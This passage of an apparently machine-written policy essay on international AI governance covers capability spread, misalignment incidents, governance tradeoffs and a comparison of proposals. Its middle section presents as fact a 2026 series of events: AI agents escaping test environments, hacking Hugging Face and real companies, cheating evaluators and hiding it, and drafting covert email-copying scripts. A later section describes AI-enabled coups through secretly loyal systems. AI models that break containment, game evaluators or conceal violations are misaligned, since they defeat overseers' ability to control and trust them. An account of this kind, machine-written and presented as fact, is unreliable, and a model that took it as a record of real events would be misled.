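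Efforts to lengthen the lag itself should focus on the decision to publish a model. That would call for evaluation before release and an agreement not to publish dangerous models, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose. The United States couldn't do this alone, because Chinese companies made all the leading open models named here. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models doesn't cover open ones.

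Fast spread is a weaker argument against chip controls if the worry is a race between states than if it is misuse by small groups. A state with a published model still needs chips to run millions of copies of it or to train a better one. Verifying large data centres could therefore remain useful to rival governments long after it had stopped being much use against small groups.

A larger trial in biology could change some of these views. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group, around four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6 per cent success rate. They should test both current closed models and open models without safeguards. If novices succeeded much more often with the open models, the case for restricting publication would be far stronger. If they still failed, governments could worry less about novices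 and concentrate on people who already have laboratory training.

The most useful measurement for cyberattacks is how long an open model takes to match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the same simulated networks, preferably with active defenders added. Seven months would mean that the lag had not changed despite an unusually large advance, and that defenders should plan for a similar delay next time. Two years would suggest that the newest capabilities are harder to copy, and that controls can delay their spread for longer than the current figures imply. Inspectors could also visit a random sample of the places where exported chips are supposed to be, which would give the first good estimate of how many have gone missing.

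## Whether misalignment can be fixed in time

If dangerous capabilities spread more slowly, governments have more time to prepare for malicious users, but the leading developers' own AI systems don't become safer. The safety of those systems depends on whether researchers can fix misalignment before the systems become too capable for people to correct.

Some people expect developers to fix misalignment with ordinary engineering, by building more secure test environments, watching their systems more closely and repairing faults as they appear. If that works, states can let companies proceed carefully, and have little reason to pay for a shared laboratory or accept a halt. Others think difficult research might solve the problem but could easily come too late, so they want states to pool their research. MIRI and other supporters of a halt think no known method would align a superhuman system.

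For years, the debate over whether misalignment can be fixed in time relied mostly on theory and laboratory experiments. In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations during tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training and testing agents on cybersecurity tasks. The agents got past network restrictions, communicated between runs that should have been separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide the cheating, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps. The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control* adds that some tasks were effectively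 impossible to complete as intended, and that the agents then looked for other ways to satisfy the evaluation.

The attack on Hugging Face's production systems lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*.

OpenAI and an outside team each investigated how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The outside team consisted of two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research. Both reports came out on 26 August, OpenAI's at 37 pages and the independent one at 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says the outside team spent six days working at OpenAI. Six days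 is not long to investigate an episode in which agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, a figure from Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

OpenAI first saw the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a security issue, but later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*). It also admitted a management failure. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue.

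### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with an outside contractor.

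Three models were involved, and they behaved differently when signs appeared that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised this in all four of its runs and continued. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of a company's data.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Its written reasoning noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was still in a simulation.
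- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic calls the breaches closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. It is somewhat encouraged that the newest model chose to stop, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. Anthropic was judging its own products, and the outside review it was arranging with METR had not yet taken place. Opus 4.7's behaviour is hard to explain as a simple misunderstanding, even on Anthropic's account, because in two of its runs the model recognised a real company and reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

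Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer that ran a million similar tests could expect around 43 break-ins. Homeland Security News Wire's *The 'War Games' Problem* reports that later disclosures raised the number of companies Claude had hacked to four, and that Google's Gemini hacked three in other experiments.

### The British institute's 122 runs

In late July Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem. It ran a cybersecurity evaluation 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), the attempts failed and, as far as the institute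 knows, nobody suffered real-world harm.

AISI's rate of ten runs in 122, or 8 per cent, is far higher than Anthropic's one in 23,500, but AISI counted attempts, all of them unsuccessful, while Anthropic counted break-ins. AISI also investigated itself and asks people to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance", according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. The public cannot buy either model in the configuration AISI used, and AISI had switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards against misuse. Missing safeguards make an attack easier to carry out, but they don't explain why an agent chose a target that nobody had given it.

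### Two readings

LeCun told Fortune that he has "zero concerns" about these incidents (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He considers them entirely preventable and blames poor oversight and badly designed test environments. In his view, the agents did exactly what people had asked them to do. The legal scholar writing for Homeland Security News Wire agrees that software given a goal without limits will try every way of reaching it, and notes that computer scientists have known this for decades.

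The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls the Hugging Face case one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of a possible route to losing control. But its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) accepts much of LeCun's diagnosis and gives neglect of basic cybersecurity as the default interpretation. The panel is more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. It doesn't predict a severe loss of control or estimate when one might happen.

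Part of this dispute is about words. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* replies to people who say the AI was only doing what it was told that misalignment was always going to work that way. By the usual definition, cheating on a test counts as misalignment even if the developers told the system to pass. LeCun could accept this and still think that a well-built test environment solves the problem. The panel doubts that it will keep solving it, because better planning helps an agent to pursue a bad goal too. The two readings lead to different predictions:

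| Change | If the failures are mainly engineering | If training produces the wrong aims |
|---|---|---|
| Developers improve containment and state the rules clearly | Incidents become rare and stay rare | Agents keep trying, and some eventually succeed |
| Models become more capable | They understand the rules better and follow them | They hide violations better |
| Developers train away one kind of cheating | Cheating falls generally | Other kinds appear |

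The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic's newest model behaved best, as the engineering reading predicts. But most of the unsanctioned actions AISI found came from Mythos 5, one of the most capable models available. Poor design at a single company also can't explain why agents from several developers did similar things. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the testing organisation Apollo Research, points out in Scientific American that developers stand to gain billions of dollars by removing this behaviour and still haven't done so. He also says the science is too immature to show whether the behaviour is inevitable.

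A case that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November complicates the view that misalignment is an engineering problem, because a fix for one fault may have caused another. Hindustan Times reports that an agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but is not certain, that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read.

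### Signs of progress

Developers have shown that they can reduce particular failures. In July OpenAI described an internal model that kept getting around restrictions to finish its tasks. The company took the model offline, added safeguards, and trained it to remember its instructions better during long tasks. Dean Ball of OpenAI recommended careful measurement and monitoring, transparency and "an engineering mentality". In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi welcomes all this but doubts that developers can rely for long on catching models that are getting better at escaping. He thinks repeated patching hides an underlying fault in training that nobody yet knows how to fix.

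AI systems may help to find out whether misalignment can be fixed in time. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its automated alignment researchers, AI systems that carry out safety research, had mitigated ten target failures, and compared their work with that of 28 human researchers. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to speed up safety research without recruiting thousands of people. But people had identified the ten failures in advance. The hardest part of alignment may be finding a failure that nobody has noticed, especially if the system doing the research shares it.

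Developers also rate misaligned behaviour in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. These ratings are useful for comparing models on the same tests, but they can improve while the danger grows. In April 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model and the one that probably posed the greatest alignment risk. A more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves, and people trust it with harder work. The ratings also depend on the model behaving in tests as it would elsewhere. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, thezvi reports that Mythos Preview tried to cheat 7.8 per cent of the time in AISI's tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6 per cent.

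### Signs that the problem is getting harder

One of the best ways to catch misbehaviour is to read the reasoning a model writes as it works. Anthropic learned this way that Opus 4.7 had recognised a real company and carried on. OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, harder to monitor. If this continues with later models, investigators will know what an agent did but less about why, and the dispute between LeCun and the panel will be harder to settle.

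OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that in internal tests the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had known about this type of failure since at least the summer and had strong commercial reasons to fix it, so the delay is evidence that the problem is hard to fix. It also shows that a developer can find such a fault before release and act on it. Supporters of the engineering approach can reasonably count that as a success, as long as tests keep revealing the faults.

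One of the independent investigators of the Hugging Face break-in isn't confident that misalignment will be fixed in time. In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the investigator called the break-in a major warning shot and possibly the last.

### How much time there is

The panel's preliminary report, published in July, estimates that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. If a system can now do tasks that take a person 16 hours, it would need about seven more doublings to do tasks that take a year, or about 2,000 working hours. That would take a little over two years at the faster rate and about four at the slower one, though the trend could slow before then.

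Forecasts of when AI will do AI research by itself vary widely. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that the chance of an AI system building its own successor with no human involvement was about 30 per cent by 2027 and roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in April and May about a broader goal, AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at mainly non-physical work. The experts' median date was 2050, assuming that it arrives this century.

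These forecasts are partly about different things, since AI could automate AI research long before it could do every office job. Companies also have an incentive to sound close to success. Some caution is supported by a small independent test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists who had originally studied the questions rejected both results.

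Automated research won't necessarily help safety research catch up. If it makes all AI research three times as fast, a safety method that would have arrived five years after the dangerous system would still arrive 20 months after it. Automation can make the safety method arrive first only if it speeds up safety research more than other AI research.

People who agree about how hard alignment is may therefore want different institutions because they disagree about time. The following table again supposes a shared programme that doubles the pace of safety research, and shows the least that would produce a method before the dangerous system:

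| Research needed at today's pace | Dangerous system in 3 years | Dangerous system in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Nothing extra | Nothing extra |
| 5 years | Shared programme | Nothing extra |
| 10 years | Shared programme and a 2-year delay | Nothing extra |
| 30 years | Shared programme and a 12-year delay | Shared programme |

Someone who concludes from the summer's incidents that alignment needs thirty years of research can still oppose a halt if she expects dangerous systems in twenty years rather than three. Both timelines are uncertain, so she might also support preparing for a delay that she hopes won't be needed.

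### What would change people's minds

LeCun's explanation would be much weaker if agents broke clear rules inside a test environment that independent security experts had approved. AISI could repeat its evaluation under those conditions, telling each agent exactly which systems it may attack and simulating the internet so that nobody gets hurt. If agents still tried to attack forbidden targets in about 8 per cent of runs, leaky test environments could not be the main cause. If the attempts nearly stopped, and stayed rare in the next few generations of models, the panel's more serious concern would lose much of its support.

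Even if a model committed no violations in 122 test runs, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 2.5 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). Showing that the rate was below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a violation, and even then the model might have behaved well only because it recognised the test.

People who think no known method will work should become more hopeful if a change in training removed failures it hadn't targeted, and kept doing so as models improved. Automated researchers could face a stricter version of Anthropic's test, in which a separate team hides faults in a model and the researchers have to find and repair them without being told what they are. Scher and colleagues might still say that the hardest problems will appear only in superhuman systems. No test on today's models can fully rule that out, so some disagreement about a halt would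 remain even after very good results.

Outsiders need much more access to learn which reading is right. METR wants independent experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder. In September Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards that would start with comparable tests and reports of incidents across borders, according to Biometric Update. Without comparable tests, a fall in violations from 8 per cent to 2 per cent could mean either that the models had improved or that the second laboratory had set an easier task.

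## Functions that lower several risks, and functions that trade one for another

Governments have to choose institutions before anyone knows how fast AI capabilities will spread or how hard alignment is. A function that lowers several risks is attractive because it helps whichever of them turns out to be serious. But many functions lower one risk while raising another, and people who disagree about which risk is worse will disagree about whether to adopt them.

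### Four strategies rated on four risks

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four broad strategies. Both work at MIRI, and they favour the first:

- Off Switch and Halt: states build the means to stop dangerous AI work anywhere, and eventually use them.
- US National Project: the American government races to build superintelligence and gain control of AI worldwide.
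- Light-Touch: companies carry on with little government intervention.
- Threat of Sabotage: states hold each other back by threatening to attack AI projects, much as Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
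| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgement, based mainly on the general description of each strategy. The three Low ratings for a halt therefore seem to apply to a halt that states manage to enforce. Difficulty of implementation appears in a separate list of drawbacks, so a reader who expects a halt to collapse after a few years would rate it differently.

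Lock-in means the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of lock-in as Mid under their preferred strategy, and they don't rate it Low under any strategy. They accept that somebody could abuse an off switch for authoritarian ends, but hope careful design and enforcement by many states would reduce the danger.

The table rates both a halt and an American national project Low for misuse, which gives someone who fears only misuse little reason to choose one over the other, but it puts them at opposite ends of the scale for war. The table has no column for present harms and no row for joint development, which Barnett and Scher mention only as something that might follow a halt.

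### Sharing access and preventing proliferation

Countries without AI industries want capable models, but each new group of users may include an attacker. Gomes cites a count showing that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the chips used for AI. For many other countries, an open-weight model that runs on ordinary servers is one of the few ways to use AI under their own control, but a criminal can download the same model and remove its safeguards.

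Gomes describes one compromise, a subsidised cloud service that monitors its customers. He prefers building safeguards into chips. The chips would prove cryptographically what software they were running and limit the computing power available to any work without such a proof. Developers could then distribute models widely while someone still checked how people ran them.

The monitored cloud is the better option for now because it doesn't require anyone to replace the chips already in use. But a provider that can cut off a terrorist can also cut off a health ministry, as users of Fable 5 discovered in June. Contracts with providers in more than one country would reduce that risk. For a model that could help make a biological weapon, though, no form of wide access is likely to be safe enough, and some countries would have to go without access.

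### Export controls and trust between rivals

A government that denies its rival chips slows the rival down, but also gives it reason to think that the government wants to win. In the game where both states fear losing control, restraint is worthwhile only if each thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to hold back. If export controls reduced China's estimate of that likelihood from 60 to 40 per cent, China would do better to race.

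Controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which would weaken later attempts to track chips. A national crash programme would damage trust even more. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that an American one would prompt a similar project in China and make agreements to limit AI's risks much harder.

The best remedy is probably to give the restricted country a way out of the restrictions. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative plan from the research organisation Forethought, includes one. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.) Countries that agreed to stop training the most advanced models would get cheap but restricted access to the project's systems, a share of its equity, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.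 Countries that refused would lose AI-related trade.

This would make the controls a penalty for racing, which cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma requires. China might still reject the offer, since it would have to give up its own AI development in return for promises from a project that the United States largely controlled. A more modest exchange, such as supplying chips to data centres that accept inspection, would require less trust.

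### Inspection and the security of secrets

An inspector who learns enough to check an AI system may also learn enough to copy it. If that knowledge leaked, it could help both a rival state and a terrorist group, so inspections meant to prevent misalignment could worsen an AI race and increase misuse.

When both sides know what to test for, a neutral data centre can run the test and report only the result. This works less well when investigators don't know what they are looking for. To find out whether someone has secretly trained a model to serve them, auditors may need to follow unexpected clues. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) recommends giving auditors nearly everything a thief would want: the model's internals and training data, and ideally the training code with a detailed history of changes.

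If a company refused, Forethought would accept an internal team with full access and outside auditors with less. This would protect the company's secrets, but the internal team might have to investigate its own bosses, so its members would need legal protection and a way to report to someone outside the company.

The conflict is even harder to avoid with deterrence by sabotage. Barnett and Scher point out that security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists out, yet weak enough for rival states to watch a project and sabotage it. A developer that improved its defences against thieves could unintentionally weaken deterrence.

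### Joint development and concentrated power

Joint development leaves fewer competitors, which appeals to people who fear a race but bothers people who fear concentrated power. The latter worry that a small group could use AI to take over a country, perhaps permanently.

*AI-Enabled Coups* is about systems well beyond today's, which would surpass top human experts in areas such as weapons design, political strategy and cyberattacks. The argument begins with the fact that even dictators need other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can leak plans, and workers can strike. Forethought describes how AI could remove these limits:

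- Open loyalty: a head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally.
- Secret loyalty: the head of an AI project orders its systems to build successors that secretly serve him. Each generation passes the loyalty on, and eventually the army buys the result.
- Exclusive access: a few people keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a takeover, hack military equipment or design new weapons.

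These dangers reinforce each other. Someone with exclusive access to the best AI systems could use them to hide a secret loyalty from auditors who had only weaker ones. That person wouldn't need to control the whole army to seize power. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

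A single AI project would make a coup easier. It might supply most of the army's AI and also be the only organisation with enough expertise to check that AI. If the government had merged the project's competitors into it, its lead could last for years. With several independent projects, the army could buy from more than one and have each examine the others' work. Forethought therefore advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless they need to in order to reduce other risks, and to build in protections against a coup if they do centralise it.

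Solving alignment would not remove the danger of dictatorship, because an AI system that obeyed a would-be dictator would be more useful to him than one that didn't.

Power could also become concentrated without anyone plotting to seize it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how governments might come to depend on a company's AI for critical operations, which would gradually give the company political power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that leading countries or companies could use a temporary advantage to shape international regulation and make their dominance permanent. This could happen through an international AI body if the state with the most votes at its founding wrote rules that kept everyone else from catching up.

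*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably objects that concentration of power alone does not establish catastrophe. An argument for catastrophe must also explain how the power would become harmful and why the usual means of correction would fail. Forethought's scenarios explain much of this, but they all assume AI far more capable than today's. Three of the four ways Forethought describes to stage a coup with military AI also require the army to have already adopted such systems. Nobody can yet say how likely any of this is. Still, precautions such as buying military AI from several suppliers and letting no single person command enough of it to stage a coup are small burdens compared with a permanent dictatorship.

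Spreading capable AI more widely would make a coup harder but misuse easier. When sharing with the public is too dangerous, Forethought proposes sharing the systems with many people inside AI projects, oversight bodies, and the executive and legislature. *Keep the Future Human* doubts that open models would be enough to disperse power, since open alternatives have not ended the dominance of Microsoft, Apple and Google in operating systems.

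Someone who mainly fears a race may rank a joint project first, but fear of concentrated power can change that ranking. Forethought judges that a joint project would concentrate power less than an American government project but more than regulated private companies. Someone who mainly fears a dictatorship would therefore rank regulated companies first, a joint project second and a national project last.

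### What an Intelsat-style project could fix

The satellite organisation Intelsat used its voting rules to limit the power of its leading member, the United States. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and a guarantee of at least 50.5 per cent. But fourteen kinds of important decision required a further 12.5 per cent from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 per cent, so the United States also needed some European support. New agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40 per cent.

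Forethought's 2026 plan would adapt this model to AI. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as which goals to give the system or whether to release its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. The plan suggests nine founders, so six would have to agree and any four could block a major decision.

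The project would also have physical safeguards. Half of its data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allowed, the project would encrypt the model's weights and split them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require at least six founders.

These measures protect well against one government taking over the project, but less well against the people who run it. Delegates could vote for a system without knowing that it was loyal to the project's director, and a kill switch helps only if somebody notices a problem in time. The weights also have to be unlocked while the system runs, so security inside the data centres would matter as much as the voting rules.

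Intelsat's members renegotiated their agreement while the Americans still needed them to host ground stations. Forethought's draft treaty could delay its permanent arrangements until five years after AGI arrives. By then the United States might have little need for its partners and little reason to give up votes. Partners who want a cap on the American share should therefore ask for it at the start.

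Forethought tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option, though concentrated power is one of its main hesitations. The Intelsat study does not claim that joint development is the right approach. Both positions fit the evidence, since Intelsat shows that a leading state can accept limits on its power, but not that it would do so for a technology that might make its allies unnecessary.

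### Alignment and misuse

An AI system that does what its user wants is safer if the user is decent and more dangerous otherwise. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines this tradeoff for hypothetical AI that surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work.

Making AI systems follow instructions more reliably helps legitimate users such as hospitals, but it also helps malicious people carry out their plans. Suppose a plan has twenty steps and each has to work. If the system follows instructions correctly 90 per cent of the time at each step, the whole plan succeeds about 12 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent, it succeeds about 82 per cent of the time.

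Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques probably increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Companies use human feedback to make models helpful and honest, and both qualities would make dangerous advice more useful. Training models to refuse harmful requests lowers this risk, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. Anyone who has a model's weights can also use alignment techniques to give it malicious aims.

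The tradeoff isn't inevitable. Developers could align a system with everyone's interests instead of its user's, or give it goals with clear limits. A system might also be aligned well enough not to seize power, but not well enough to reliably help someone carry out a long criminal plan. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think robustness (making safeguards hard to break), AI control (restricting and monitoring systems that may be misaligned) and especially good governance seem essential.

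This gives a shared safety laboratory a reason to consider who could use each result before publishing it. For now, only a model's developer has the access needed to change its internal activity, unless the weights leak or the developer publishes them. Publishing a method for changing that activity would be less risky if states also kept the weights of the most dangerous models secure. People who fear misalignment therefore have a reason to support some of the controls that people who fear misuse want.

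### Scientific assessment

Scientific assessment is useful under every threat model because all of them depend on disputed facts. In 2023 Britain led 28 countries and the European Union in launching the report that became the *International AI Safety Report*. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues credit the original project with achieving a great deal quickly but note its narrow scope and limited set of stakeholders.

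The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a wider remit. Its 40 members began three-year terms in February 2026. They produce an annual report synthesizing existing research, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The panel's *Preliminary Report*, published in July, covers seven fields, including security, the economy, human rights and child safety. Panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio said science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, either by itself or through malicious users, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

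The panel can also respond to events. When it published its September brief on the Hugging Face break-in, Bengio listed three conditions that could lead to loss of control, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. This list is useful for choosing institutions because alignment research deals with the goal, limits on training with the capability, and containment with the environment.

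Assessment can slow a race if it convinces both governments that a system built in haste might escape control. But a report that AI will soon bring enormous military advantages might persuade a government to spend more on winning. The panel also warns that governments may get clear evidence too late to use it. They could partly address this by agreeing in advance how they would respond to particular findings.

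### Reporting incidents across borders

Shared reports of AI incidents would also help people who worry about very different AI risks. A system tested in one country can do damage in another, and Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* describes how a local failure could spread rapidly across borders. If each government received reports only from its own companies, it might miss a fault that had already appeared abroad.

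Suppose an American company's AI agent broke into a hospital's computers in Shanghai. Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the US government. A prompt report from the company, passed on through an agreed channel, would make retaliation less likely. The same report could help safety researchers learn why the agent had left its test environment, help other hospitals check for the flaw it used, and help patients find out whether anyone had seen their records.

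In their October letter, scientists ask for an international body to collect reports of containment failures. A register for all four threat models would also need to cover deliberate misuse and harms such as wrongful accusations of fraud. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, cautions that the methods of aviation, medicine and cybersecurity may not be enough for more capable agents, according to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*.

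Reporting incidents can increase the risk of misuse, because a detailed account of an attack can teach others how to repeat it. Software companies handle this by warning those affected first and publishing the details after a fix is available. The body would also have to avoid punishing developers for reporting honestly. If one developer reported forty incidents and another reported two, the second might be safer, or it might not be looking for incidents.

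### Wide support and low cost

The General Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations. The United States and Paraguay voted against. Newsday reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

The support is this broad partly because the panel requires little of governments. A panel that reviews published research can't close a data centre or demand a company's records, and a government can vote for it without changing any policy. But that doesn't fully explain the support, because the American government opposed even this modest body and called it an overreach of the UN's mandate.

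Functions that take little effort can still be valuable. A pilot who reports a near miss may spend half an hour on a form that prevents a crash years later. The report is valuable because investigators read it and an authority can order airlines to make changes. Assessment and incident reporting for AI will prevent little harm unless somebody has similar authority, and support for that authority is likely to be weaker than support for assessment and reporting.

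Governments could show how much they value these functions by accepting some of the burden that comes with them. They could require companies to give the panel confidential access to test results, or to report serious incidents within a few days. If most of the panel's 117 supporters agreed to that, including countries with large AI companies, their vote would look more serious.

### An example with weights

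The simple calculation below uses invented scores to show how people who agree about what each function does can still prefer different ones. A positive score means that a function reduces a risk, and a negative score means that it increases the risk.

| Function | Misuse | Misalignment | Race | Present harms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier controls | 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Joint development | −1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
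| Scientific assessment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With equal weights, assessment wins. It scores 1 whatever the weights are, provided they add up to 1.

If someone gives a race weight *w* and splits the remaining weight equally among the other three risks, joint development scores 3*w*, because its scores of −1, 1 and 0 on those risks cancel out. It overtakes assessment when *w* exceeds 1/3. Equal weighting gives a race 1/4, so a fairly small change in priorities changes which function scores highest.

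If the extra weight goes on misuse instead, supplier controls score 3*w* − (1 − *w*)/3, which is higher than assessment's score when *w* exceeds 0.4.

Suppose we add concentrated power as a fifth risk, and joint development scores −3 on it while assessment scores 0. With equal weights, the average for joint development falls from 0.75 to 0. A race would then need a weight of about 0.43 before joint development beat assessment. Two people who agree on every other number could therefore reach different conclusions if only one of them includes concentrated power.

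The averages also hide irreversible harm, because a large gain on one risk can offset a loss on another. That is reasonable if people can repair the loss, but much less so if the loss is human extinction or a permanent dictatorship. Someone might sensibly reject any function that carried a serious risk of either, however well it scored on other risks.

Timing also matters. An assessment could improve later decisions about supplier controls, but if governments waited several years for it, there might be more suppliers to control. Members of a joint project would find it easier to agree on voting rules before one of them had a decisive lead.

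Governments can also combine these functions. Assessment requires few enough resources that they can add it to either supplier controls or joint development. Combining supplier controls with joint development is harder if the country denied chips is also the rival whose cooperation would end the race.

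## Do proposals follow their authors' beliefs about risk?

In the example with invented scores, a small change in the weight on one risk changed which function came first. In real proposals, knowing what the designers fear only sometimes predicts the institution they will design. People with the same fear have proposed very different institutions, and the same institution has had supporters with different fears.

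### Eight proposals compared

The table below compares eight proposals from 2023 to 2026. One is "Chips for Peace", a 2024 plan by Cullen O'Keefe modelled on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Hatz (2025) explains in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that participating countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together restrict the supply of essential inputs to everyone else. In another proposal, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, envisage a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in overall charge.

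The second column gives the main risk used to justify each proposal, or "several" if none has priority. The third gives the function that could most restrict what a company or state does, or the main function if none could restrict them. The entries are one reader's judgement, and the proposers might describe their plans differently.

| Proposal | Risk put first | Function with most power | Members |
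|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2023) | Several | Setting standards, perhaps with monitoring | Differ between the four bodies |
| Klein and Patrick (2024) | Several | None in particular | Differ between institutions |
| O'Keefe (2024) | Unsafe frontier AI | Supplier controls | States that accept the plan's commitments |
| UN resolution 78/311 (2024) | Unequal access | Capacity-building | All UN members |
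| Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) | A race for dominance | Sabotage by rival states | None, since each state acts for itself |
| Scher and colleagues (2025) | Misalignment | A halt | The United States and China, then as many states as possible |
| *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* | Several | Standards and oversight through a UN platform | All UN members |
| Finnish and Norwegian call (2026) | Loss of control | Standards and verification | All UN members |

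Five of the eight proposals prioritize one risk. Three of those five choose a function one would expect for that risk: capacity-building for unequal access, a halt for misalignment, and standards with verification for loss of control. O'Keefe's plan is harder to judge because it applies supplier controls to unsafe frontier AI, which can be unsafe through misuse or misalignment, and such controls suit misuse better. Hendrycks and colleagues fear a race but rely mainly on sabotage, whereas many others who fear one want verification or joint development.

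Three out of five is weak evidence, because these are prominent proposals, not a random sample, and anyone arguing for an institution will tend to begin with a problem it could solve. The other three can't be used to test the claim, since a proposal that covers every risk is compatible with almost any function.

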